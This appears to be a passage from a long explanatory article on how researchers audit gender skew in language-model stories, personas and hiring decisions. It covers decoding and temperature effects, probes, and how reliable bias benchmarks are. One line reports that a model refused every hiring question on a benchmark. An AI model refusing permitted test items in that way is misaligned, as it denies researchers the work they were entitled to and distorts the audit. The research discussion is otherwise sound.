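Raising the temperature within the range an interface allows can't restore variety once a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick one option with 70 percent probability and another with 30 percent. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it picked the first every time. On some of their tasks, the most likely token was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up. Getting back to 70–30 would take a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70 and 30. A story request doesn't ask for a random pick,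 so these results may not apply to the gender of doctors in stories. But the mismatch between GPT-4o's description and its picks is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of how often it writes men.

Auditors can no longer vary these settings on some models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. An error message would be safer, because an auditor who tried to vary the temperature of such a model would repeat one unknown setting without being told. The forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is switched off.

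### Diffusion language models

The choice of decoding method matters more in a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Che and colleagues mainly studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. A single forward pass (one run of the network) on a completely blank story gives the probability of every token at every position, and they took two estimates from these probabilities.

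The first measure estimates how often the protagonist is female. It uses the position near the start of the story where a gendered pronoun or "they" is most probable, and divides the probability of female pronouns there by the combined probability of female and male pronouns. The second measure covers all the pronouns in the story. Summing the probability of a female pronoun over every position gives the expected number of female pronouns, and the same sum for male pronouns gives the female share of the total.

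The share of pronouns that are female differs from the share of protagonists who are female when stories about one gender use more pronouns. If half the protagonists are women, and stories about women contain six gendered pronouns while stories about men contain four, then 60 percent of the pronouns are female. Pronouns that refer to other characters widen the difference. An audit that compared the pronoun share with the protagonist share could report a 10-point skew that came only from the change of measure.

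To check the readings, Che and colleagues generated 120 stories for each of 60 occupations, at temperature 1 and one token per step. Each set of 120 stories took 120 × 96 = 11,520 forward passes, while the reading took one. The predicted and counted pronoun shares had a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. The average error was 4.9 points, compared with 3.2 expected from sampling noise alone, and the reading overestimated the female share by 2.6 points in both models. The protagonist estimate also matched the stories to within sampling error. However, the stories were poor, and at this temperature most of LLaDA's contained stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. The check therefore shows that the reading matches the model's distribution, but not that it matches text of publishable quality.

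### How the sampler changes the share

To get readable text, the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.5, set top-p to 0.9 and filled two blanks per step. They used a regression on log-odds to compare the share of female protagonists in the stories with the one-pass estimate across 180 prompts. A slope of 1 means that the share in the stories tracks the estimate, and a higher slope means that the stories are more skewed than the estimate. With a slope of 1.80 and no other shift, an estimate of 70 percent corresponds to 82 percent in the stories.

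| How the sampler fills the blanks | Slope, LLaDA | Slope, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.17 | 3.48 |
| Keeps the drawn tokens with the highest probability | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Picks the surest positions, ignoring which token it drew | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Random order | 1.49 | 2.16 |
| Draws the protagonist's gender first | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The second row shows the sampling method that LLaDA uses by default and Dream offers as an option. At each step, the sampler draws a token for every blank but keeps only the most probable ones. Suppose a blank has "he" at 0.6 and "she" at 0.4. If the sampler draws "she", that token scores lower than "he" would have, so the sampler is more likely to discard it and draw again at the next step, when it may draw "he". In LLaDA this multiplied the odds of the likelier gender by about 2.3, which is enough to lower "she" from 40 percent to 22 percent. Changing one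 line of code so that the score ignores the drawn token removes this effect.

Reading the model's probabilities doesn't remove the effect of the order in which it fills positions. When a model fills the positions it is most confident about first, the text it writes before any pronoun tends to make a male character more likely. On prompts where the one-pass estimate was between 40 and 60 percent women, LLaDA's default confidence order produced about 14 percentage points fewer women than parity, while random order showed no such shift. To isolate the cause, Che and colleagues stopped LLaDA's stories just before the first gendered word and finished them all in random order. Stories begun in confidence order had 69 percent male protagonists, compared with 49 percent for those begun in random order. Filling more tokens per step increased the default's skew on the same balanced prompts, raising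 the male share from 55 percent with one token per step to 80 percent with four.

The study's most striking example is the manager. LLaDA's one-pass estimate was 66 percent women, but its default sampler wrote a woman in only 21 percent of stories. Favoring the likelier gender can't by itself turn a female majority into a male one, so the earlier text must have shifted the odds first. The manager is an extreme case, since the fitted line for LLaDA, which includes a shift towards men, predicts about 60 percent women for a one-pass estimate of 66 percent.

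Changing the temperature was a poor remedy. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.3 lowered the slope for LLaDA's default sampler only from 2.00 to 1.43. The sampler that ignores the drawn token reached a slope of 1, but only at temperatures where its text was incoherent.

Che and colleagues propose choosing the gender first, drawing it from either the one-pass estimate or a chosen target. Their method then writes "she" or "he" into a suitable blank and generates the rest with the usual sampler. Both models came within 1.4 points of a 50–50 target, and at least 98 percent of stories kept the chosen gender. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but about 3 percent of those stories treated the protagonist's gender as remarkable, compared with under 0.5 percent by default. The main effect of telling the model not to infer gender from the occupation was that it left the gender unstated in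 about half of the stories.

### When a probe can detect bias

Some auditors instead examine the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to distinguish, for example, texts about men from texts about women. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

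In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models, mostly old and small. When every sentence named the group, as in "He is a doctor", the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30 percent of 300 sentences named the group and the rest had random labels, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

Their theory explains most of that drop. Take one text from each group. The chance that neither is marked is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probe can then only guess. In the other 51 percent of pairs, an ideal probe with well-separated groups gets the order right:

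0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755

A trained probe falls a little short of this limit because it learns from a finite sample. More complex classifiers did worse on average.

The theory also gives the smallest marked fraction that a test can detect. With 300 held-out texts and well-separated groups, even an ideal probe needs about 6 percent of the texts to be marked for a 50 percent chance of a significant result, and about 9 percent for an 80 percent chance. Halving the marked fraction roughly quadruples the number of texts required. In simulations, trained probes needed a marked fraction 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum.

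Hai and Li advise auditors to report a null result below that minimum as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". They also found that treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments produced false positives in 22 to 37 percent of tests, instead of the expected 5 percent.

A high AUC doesn't establish that a model's stories are skewed. A model that writes equal numbers of male and female doctors still has to distinguish "he" from "she", so a probe could score 1.000 on it too. Hai and Li came closer to testing for skew when they trained a gender probe on gender-marked sentences and applied it to sentences about 16 professions that mentioned no gender. Its scores separated mostly male from mostly female professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The models' internal activity therefore carries occupational stereotypes even when the text gives no gender,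 but the theory gives no way to convert a probe's score into the share of characters who are male.

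## What audits of stories and personas have found

Models from before about 2023 made most characters men in most occupations. In English, most of the newer models that auditors have tested make most characters women, including doctors. Occupations still differ, so a carpenter is still far more likely than a nurse to be a man.

### Doctors, surgeons and nurses

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, a study in the journal *JAMA Network Open*, asked four models for 500 stories each about a doctor, a surgeon and a nurse. They combined ten openings with ten endings and ran each of the 100 resulting prompts five times per profession, so no single wording could dominate the result. Three language models identified the pronouns, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 1,000 stories by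 hand. These are the male shares, from the winter of 2023–24:

| Writer | Doctors, percent male | Surgeons, percent male | Nurses, percent male |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 32 | 36 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 | 41 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| US workforce, 2022 | 61 | 82 | 12 |

Women's share of GPT-4's doctors was 34 points above parity and 45 points above their share in the workforce. Women were 80 percent of its surgeons, compared with 18 percent of surgeons in the workforce. Menz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which men were a small majority of the doctors in text from older models. In those studies, women were about 45 percent of the doctors in text from GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 43 percent in text from GPT-3.5.

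A single adjective could reverse the result. In a second round of 43,200 requests, the team put a word such as "humble", "arrogant" or "senior" in front of the profession. When the prompt called a doctor or surgeon arrogant, impolite or unempathetic, in every model fewer than 12 percent of the characters were women. GPT-4's doctors went from 16 percent male to more than 88 percent. Words for seniority also produced fewer women doctors than words for inexperience in three of the four models. Nurses stayed at least 92 percent female whatever the adjective. An audit using only plain prompts would have reported a skew towards women and missed the strong skew towards men among doctors described as unpleasant.

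### Software engineers and other occupations

The most extreme reversals come from outside medicine. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B for 100 stories about each of 20 occupations, none of them doctors. Men are 80 percent of American software engineers, but they were 1 percent of the software engineers in Gemini's stories, none in Claude's and fewer than 30 percent in GPT-4o's. In Gemini's stories, men were also only 1 percent of lawyers and 6 percent of chief executives.

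The models removed the male majority in some occupations but exaggerated it in manual jobs. Every butcher and farmer in Claude's stories was a man, although more than a quarter of real American butchers and farmers are women.

The prompt asked for "an inspiring story", which may have increased the number of women. In the medical stories, flattering adjectives were associated with more women than unflattering ones, and Mickel and colleagues found that words about inspiration distinguished the models' descriptions of women from those of men. But the word "inspiring" can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 also made most of its software engineers women in the audit of 1.5 million personas, which didn't ask for inspiring characters.

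Chen and colleagues also used a plainer prompt, and women still typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of a model's main characters. Women were at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Averaged over occupations, the share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below men's share of the workforce, depending on the model. The ten models included GPT-4o, four versions of Gemini and several small open-weight models, so the skew was not limited to one company.

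### The order of occupations

Chen and colleagues found that the models wrote a far higher share of women than the workforce contains, yet the order of occupations by share of women still followed stereotypes. These findings are compatible, although the paper calls them a paradox. If a model's male share fell from 70 to 30 percent for doctors and from 20 to 2 percent for nurses, most characters in both jobs would be women, and doctors would still be more male than nurses.

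To compare rankings, the study uses Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of occupations (5,565 pairs for 106 occupations) and subtracts the proportion that two rankings put in opposite orders from the proportion they put in the same order. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau near 0. Leaving ties aside, the taus convert to these percentages of pairs in the same order:

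| Model | Tau with stereotype ratings | Tau with US workforce | Pairs in the same order, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 87 and 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 85 and 82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | 78 and 77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.34 | 73 and 67 |

The models' order matches the stereotype ratings more closely than the real-world ranking, but by only 1.5 to 6 percent of pairs, and the study doesn't test whether those differences exceed chance. Concluding that the order resembles both rankings is therefore safer than concluding that the models follow stereotypes instead of reality.

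Large differences between occupations remain in OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues compared the odds that a character was a woman in each occupation with the odds for artists. The odds were 8.2 times as high for secretaries, 7.4 times as high for nurses, about the same for doctors, 0.23 times as high for engineers, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The odds for a secretary were thus more than 1,000 times those for a carpenter, whereas all the later training together roughly tripled the odds. However, the regression fits one set of occupation effects to all four versions of the model, so these ratios can't show whether training changed the order of the occupations.

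### How the characters are described

To examine the stereotyped wording described earlier, Mickel and colleagues grouped the words that distinguished the genders by theme. Words about care, empathy, appearance and resilience marked women in more occupations than they marked men. Words for activities such as yoga marked only women, while words for sports such as golf marked only men. Family words were an exception, marking men more often than women.

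To have enough texts about each gender to compare, the researchers kept generating until they had at least 100 personas of each gender for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 personas on average. They left out occupations in which either gender fell below 10 percent, so the results don't cover jobs in which a model writes nearly everyone as the same gender.

The personality that a prompt gives a character affects the wording of the text as well as the character's gender. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and letters, in the voices of Indian workers. Most of the prompts stated the worker's gender, so the study doesn't report what share of the characters were male. They scored each sentence by whether its meaning was closer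 to a set of male stereotypes or a set of female ones, then kept the most extreme sentence in each text. Wording was more stereotyped for manipulative, narcissistic or callous personalities than for socially desirable ones, although the effect varied between the six models. Human readers also compared 50 pairs of texts in each language, and judged the text with a stated personality more stereotyped than the one without in 66 percent of English pairs and 72 percent of Hindi pairs, which is moderate evidence given the number of pairs.

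### Newer models and other languages

Not all newer models write about women more often than men. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected more than 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models. Each prompt specified one fact about the protagonist, such as a low income, and left the rest to the model. Two models from the same company leaned in opposite directions, with women making up about 60 percent of GPT-5.4's protagonists and men about 60 percent of GPT-5 Mini's.

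The study found few links between gender and type of work, but its method was unlikely to find more. It reports a link only if a combination is at least twice as common as chance would predict. If half of a model's protagonists are men and 70 percent of its doctors are, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4, which is below the threshold. Even if every doctor were a man, the ratio would be exactly 2. The method works better for rare characteristics, and it found that all 23 models associate non-binary characters with the arts. For men and women, the lack of a reported link isn't evidence of balance. The categories are also broad, with doctors and nurses grouped together under healthcare.

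The strongest evidence of a current skew towards men comes from languages other than English. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, a study led from the World Bank, tested eight models on 12 occupations and ten household tasks. They asked each model directly who usually does the job in a given country. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked for a film script, podcast or other piece of media about a person doing it. They also surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about how they see the same roles.

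Across five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, roles averaged 44 percent male in the direct answers and 66 percent male in the generated media. For cooks, the figures were 16 and 79 percent. Converting answers such as "most often men" to percentages is imprecise, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

The shift between answers and media depended heavily on the prompt's language. It was small and not statistically significant for English prompts set in India, Kenya or Nigeria. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but Hausa showed no such increase. Zheng and colleagues also found a difference between languages, with a lower share of women in Chinese than in English. An audit in English alone could report a skew towards women in a model that writes mostly about men for many of its users.

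Labelling may account for part of the difference. Swahili and Yoruba pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so a labeller has to rely on names, titles and family terms. Kazemi and colleagues found that their labelling program matched two human readers in 97 percent of cases where both readers chose a gender, but this doesn't show how well it handled less clear cases.

The type of character matters too. GPT-5.1 made far more animals masculine than feminine in *Neutrality Bites*. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, the characters were patients. The researchers wrote 50 medical cases without stating the patient's sex and made four models answer "male" or "female", ten times per case at each temperature. At the middle temperature, the results were:

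| Model | Chose female, percent | Declined when allowed to, percent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 70 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 61 | 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 | 80 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash is also one of the ten models in Chen and colleagues' audit, where most of the workers it wrote about were women. It leaned towards men when writing about patients, which is evidence against a simple preference for female characters.

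The published margins of error, about 4 or 5 points either way, are probably too narrow. Several specialties were assigned the same sex every time, so the ten repeats of a case added little information. If every case always produced the same answer, 500 answers would provide only as much information as 50, and the margin would be about 13 points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's leans would still exceed that margin, but Claude's and DeepSeek's would not. ChatGPT's 70 percent also comes from forced choices, since it declined to guess every time the researchers allowed it to.

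### Where 70 percent male doctors are a real finding

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* has the closest published match to the example of a doctor who is male in 70 of 100 stories. In that study, the doctor was male in 27 of 40 stories, or 67.5 percent. The study appeared in November 2026 but used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by then.

With forty stories, the 95 percent interval is about 52 to 80 percent. Menz and colleagues used more than ten times as many stories from a version of the same model and measured 50 percent. The two results differ somewhat more than chance usually produces, and the labelling may have contributed. Researchers in the smaller study assigned a gender to all 360 narratives, using descriptions of the character as well as pronouns and names. If a reader assumes that a confident, authoritative doctor with no pronouns is a man, the reader's own stereotype affects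 the count.

None of these audits gives the male share of doctors for a model released in 2026. The most recent evidence on doctors in English comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and most of it suggests a skew towards women. Three of the four models in the audit of 1.5 million personas wrote more than half of their doctors as women. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, OLMo 3 wrote a higher proportion of women than the American workforce has, which implies that men made up less than 58.3 percent of its doctors.

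For current models in English, the figure of 70 percent male doctors is an illustration. Male shares at least that large occur in other settings, such as arrogant doctors written by GPT-4, manual trades in most models, and some of the media in Hindi or Yoruba.

### Possible explanations for the shift towards women

Mickel and colleagues think developers likely increased the number of women on purpose, because the change from older models is large and because family words, stereotypically linked to women, had become associated with the men instead. Based on personal communication, they also believe developers of commercial models already knew about the female majority. That knowledge would not show that developers caused the skew, and Mickel and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o-mini's training to confirm a cause.

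Some results fit poorly with a deliberate attempt at balance. Women were also overrepresented relative to the workforce in occupations where they were already the majority, such as nursing, although a correction towards parity would have lowered their share. Mirza and colleagues also requested stories about crimes. In FBI figures, most people involved in fraud and drunk driving are men, but in Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories about these crimes, about 96 percent of the characters involved were women. The prompt mentioned gender explicitly, which may have affected the answer, but no developer would plausibly have aimed for this result.

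A clumsy attempt to correct gender bias could still have produced these results. When Kazemi and colleagues added an instruction to "include diverse and balanced representation across genders", seven of the eight models overcorrected towards women. In GPT-5.1, the correlation between the generated media and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, so roles that people associate with men tended to go to women. A developer who trained a model to follow a similar principle might unintentionally produce a female majority.

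A second hypothesis is that the shift is a side effect of post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. As evidence, Chen and colleagues point to GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training and made 82 percent of its protagonists men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

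OLMo 3 allows a better test, because the Allen Institute for AI published the model as it stood after each stage. The odds ratios mentioned earlier, for a female character relative to the base model, break down like this:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests and answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
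| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Most of the rise came with the first stage, though part of that may be because the base model's prompt was worded differently. The last two stages may have added nothing. If the last stage did add something, deliberate correction is probably not the reason, because a program that checks answers to a task would not obviously reward one character gender over another.

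Post-training can't explain all of the skew toward women, either. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base version of OLMo 3 already wrote a higher proportion of women than the actual workforce has in nearly all of them. This differs sharply from GPT-2 XL and suggests that the text or methods used in recent pretraining also matter. One possible explanation is that newer training text includes stories by earlier chatbots that already favored women, but none of these studies tested this.

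Gadhia and colleagues searched the examples used in fine-tuning, an obvious possible source of the skew. The collection has about 2.1 million requests and answers, with 2,412,130 female words such as "she" and "mother" and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7 percent. A model that copied this ratio would have its odds multiplied by about 1.08, far less than 2.31. Where the examples mentioned one of the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man.

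The search doesn't rule out an effect of the text, however. The word count covers the entire collection, so it could hide a strong skew in the small share that is stories. The occupation labels came from the users' requests, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write the answers. The researchers also didn't analyze the pairs used in preference training.

The choice of training examples may affect gender skew. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was trained on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only one of the eight models Kazemi and colleagues tested whose generated media shifted towards women compared with its direct answers. A Nigerian model with the same underlying architecture shifted strongly towards men. But the result for UlizaLlama3 was only borderline significant, and the two models work in different languages.

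Post-training might instead exaggerate an existing lean. For example, if a base model makes 60 percent of its doctors women, the odds are 1.5, and squaring them gives 2.25, or 69 percent women. This would explain why many occupations end up with nearly all women or nearly all men, and why the female majority in OLMo 3 grew with each stage except in the most male-dominated jobs. It also fits the lower odds of a female character at higher temperatures. But Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's choice of words became slightly less predictable after post-training, and a general sharpening of the model's preferences would have made it more predictable. The sharpening would therefore have to be specific to gender, which their regression can't test because it applies the same training effect to every occupation.

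## Whether different audits agree

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote mostly about women when the characters were workers, and mostly chose men when they were patients. Both results may be right, because the two audits used different tasks. But an audit can also be unreliable or invalid. It is reliable if it produces the same result on new items, such as new prompts of the same kind, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A labeller that always counted the patient's pronouns instead of the doctor's would return nearly the same male share every time, making the audit reliable but not valid.

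To estimate reliability, researchers usually split a test's items into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. A half-length test is noisier than the whole one, so they apply the Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a correlation of *h* between the halves into 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*) for the full test. The result depends on how much the models differ as well as on the test. If ten models all wrote exactly 70 percent of their doctors as men, a good audit would find the skew in each, but its two halves would rank the models at random and its reliability would be about zero.

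Validity is harder to check because nobody knows a model's true bias, but one approach is to see which tests agree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared the rankings. The gender and race versions of a single test ranked models more alike than two different gender tests did, so a test's design mattered more than the group it was about. The reverse should have happened if gender tests measured gender bias. Accuracy on BBQ, the most widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it by stereotyping or by reading carelessly.

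### Ten tools on ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They rebuilt each test around occupational gender bias, with 268 items in total, and converted the answers to a common score. A positive score means the model favours men or follows stereotypes, and a negative score means it favours women.

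Two of the tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, were saturated. Nearly every model answered "unknown" or "equal" nearly every time, which left almost no differences to measure. These are the other eight:

| Test | What the model does | Average size of score | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes a persona | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
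| OpinionQA | Answers a workplace opinion survey | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | none |
| BOLD | Continues a text, scored for sentiment | 0.06 | −0.04 | none |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes a yes-or-no decision about a named person | 0.04 | 0.00 | none |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |

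Guey and colleagues overstate the evidence when they report that all eight tests detect bias. They rely on the 95 percent interval for the average size of the models' scores, which excludes zero. But the average size ignores each score's sign, so random error alone makes it positive, and the interval would exclude zero even for unbiased models. The direction of the scores is better evidence. Five tests (Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, BiasLab and Hiring) kept the same sign in at least 95 percent of resamples of their items. For Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, the sign was about equally likely to be positive or negative, and BOLD's score was tiny.

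The tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings match, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The eight tests gave 0.07 (p = 0.83), while eight random rankings would give about 0.12 on average. The rankings covered only nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused every Hiring question.

The same model can score very differently on different audits. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped score of all ten models on both Marked Personas (+0.75) and WinoBias (+0.83), but scored 0.00 on Hiring, meaning no gender skew. GPT-5.2 had the lowest Marked Personas score (+0.16) but chose women in about 81 percent of its hiring decisions. A buyer would prefer GPT-5.2 based on Marked Personas and Mistral Large based on Hiring. This contrast is uncertain, though, because Hiring has only 12 items, and choosing ten women out of 12 is not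 significantly different from choosing six.

Noise of this kind could fully explain why the rankings didn't agree. Random error reduces the expected correlation between two tests to the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If Hiring and Marked Personas measured the same thing, their expected correlation would be only √(0.56 × 0.39) = 0.47. On the same assumption, the average across all 28 pairs of tests, counting "none" as zero, would be about 0.10, below the roughly 0.12 needed for significant agreement. So the comparison would probably have found no significant agreement even if all eight tests had measured the same thing.

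### The check with weaker models

Guey and colleagues tried to determine whether the tests disagree because today's leading models are too alike to rank or because the tests measure different things. They added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, so that the models would differ more. If similarity between the models were the only problem, both the reliability of the tests and the agreement between them should have improved.

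Reliability improved on some tests, rising from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA, but agreement between the tests did not improve. Kendall's W was 0.13 across all 16 models and 0.11 among the six weaker ones (p = 0.68), and neither value differs from chance. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though they call this the better-supported interpretation and not a proof.

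The check is weaker than it looks because Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable tests, were never run on the weaker models. Of the six remaining tests, three had improved. If the other three still carried no usable signal, the highest average correlation to expect is about 0.06, which is lower than before. Testing whether the weaker models are more biased as a group is cruder but gives better evidence, because averaging over a group removes some of the noise. They were more biased on only two of the six tests. The benchmark comparison by Desai and colleagues, which used far more models and up to 1,000 items per test, also supports the conclusion.

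*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 16 reward models, which score other models' answers during training. On one gender test, 12 of the 16 preferred the stereotype. On another, six leaned towards men, four towards women and six towards neither. The correlation between the two tests' rankings of the models was 0.38, which is not statistically significant with 16 models.

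### How many items a ranking needs

The Spearman–Brown formula can also estimate how long a test must be. To raise reliability from *r* to a target *t*, the number of items has to grow by a factor of

*k* = *t*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *t*)]

Guey and colleagues chose a target of 0.8. For Marked Personas, *k* is (0.8 × 0.608) ÷ (0.392 × 0.2) = 6.2, so it would need 248 items instead of 40. BiasLab would need about 1,000 instead of 32, and Hiring about 38 instead of 12.

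These figures are very rough. The 95 percent interval for the reliability of Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97. Five items would be enough if the true value were at the upper end, but no number would be enough if it were at the lower end. The estimates apply only to models as similar to one another as these ten.

The researchers also ran every model at temperature 0, a limit that more items would not fix. They asked each item three times, but only to check that the answer stayed the same. Temperature 0 can turn a 70 percent male share into 100 percent, so the persona score can't be converted into a male share, and it probably overstates how closely the models follow stereotypes in ordinary use. The tests are also reconstructions that nobody has checked against the originals. BiasLab is the researchers' own tool, but removing it made almost no difference to the ranking result. They also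 wrote the Hiring test for this study.

The researchers repeated the comparison for social class and age. The tests again did not agree on a ranking for class (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). They agreed somewhat for age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but with only seven models, and the result was no longer significant after the researchers removed the tests that had been saturated for gender.

### Forced choices and free text

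The direction of bias seemed to depend on the format. Models favoured women when picking a candidate, but followed stereotypes when writing personas or resolving pronouns. The pattern was more extreme for class, where models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions but showed a mild bias in the opposite direction when writing personas.

A model can follow occupational stereotypes closely and still write about more women than men, so the persona score of +0.57 doesn't contradict the story audits. The same model could also favor women in hiring.

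Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, changing only the format of the question. They asked models about one person at a time (should the school hire Mary?) or made them choose between two (Mary or James?). In one set of favourable scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to compare, but treated men and women almost identically when it considered them separately. When models were offered a neutral option, they still strongly favoured one gender whenever they did choose. The difference between formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question.

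Forced choice does not always favour women. In the same experiment, models that had to choose gave stereotyped answers on BBQ and mostly attributed toxic statements to men. Hiring studies also disagree. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. But *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 real job postings and found that most of the mid-sized open models tested favoured men when choosing between equally qualified candidates, especially for better-paid jobs. The direction of the skew can even change within one study. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but recommended lower pay for the women.

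Audits should also count refusals separately. If refusals counted as neutral answers, Claude Sonnet 4 would look like one of the least biased models on the Hiring test, even though it never made a choice. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate beside the bias score.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison most relevant to stories. It examines whether a short artificial test, which the paper calls a "trick test", predicts what a model does in longer, more realistic writing. The trick test gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of male and female next words. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of a product user, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. All four tasks covered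 the same 40 occupations.

They scored each task in three ways. The first was the average distance from an even split in each occupation, in either direction. The second was the average lean towards men, which is the male share minus the female share. The third was how much more often the gender matched the occupation's stereotype than contradicted it. They then ranked seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, and correlated the short test's ranking with each of the others:

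| Realistic task | Distance from parity | Lean towards men | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is significant. Someone who used the short test to choose the Llama 2 model closest to parity would have picked the middle size. That model was the least biased in three of the nine realistic comparisons, the number expected from choosing at random among the three models.

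With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. For the lean towards men, which is closest to the skew in this article's doctor example, the short test had correlations above 0.5 with both stories and personas. It might have some predictive value there, but its correlation with language exercises was negative, which is a reason not to rely on it.

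Scores on one realistic task also did not predict scores on another. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. These comparisons added GPT-4 and Mixtral, for a total of nine models. The low correlations are probably not due to too few texts, because each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation for each task, or 1,200 per task. With that many texts, the sampling error in an overall male share is at most about 1.4 percentage points. The models are old and the main comparison used one prompt per task, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use bedtime stories to predict how a model will write personas.

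### Other prompts and other judges

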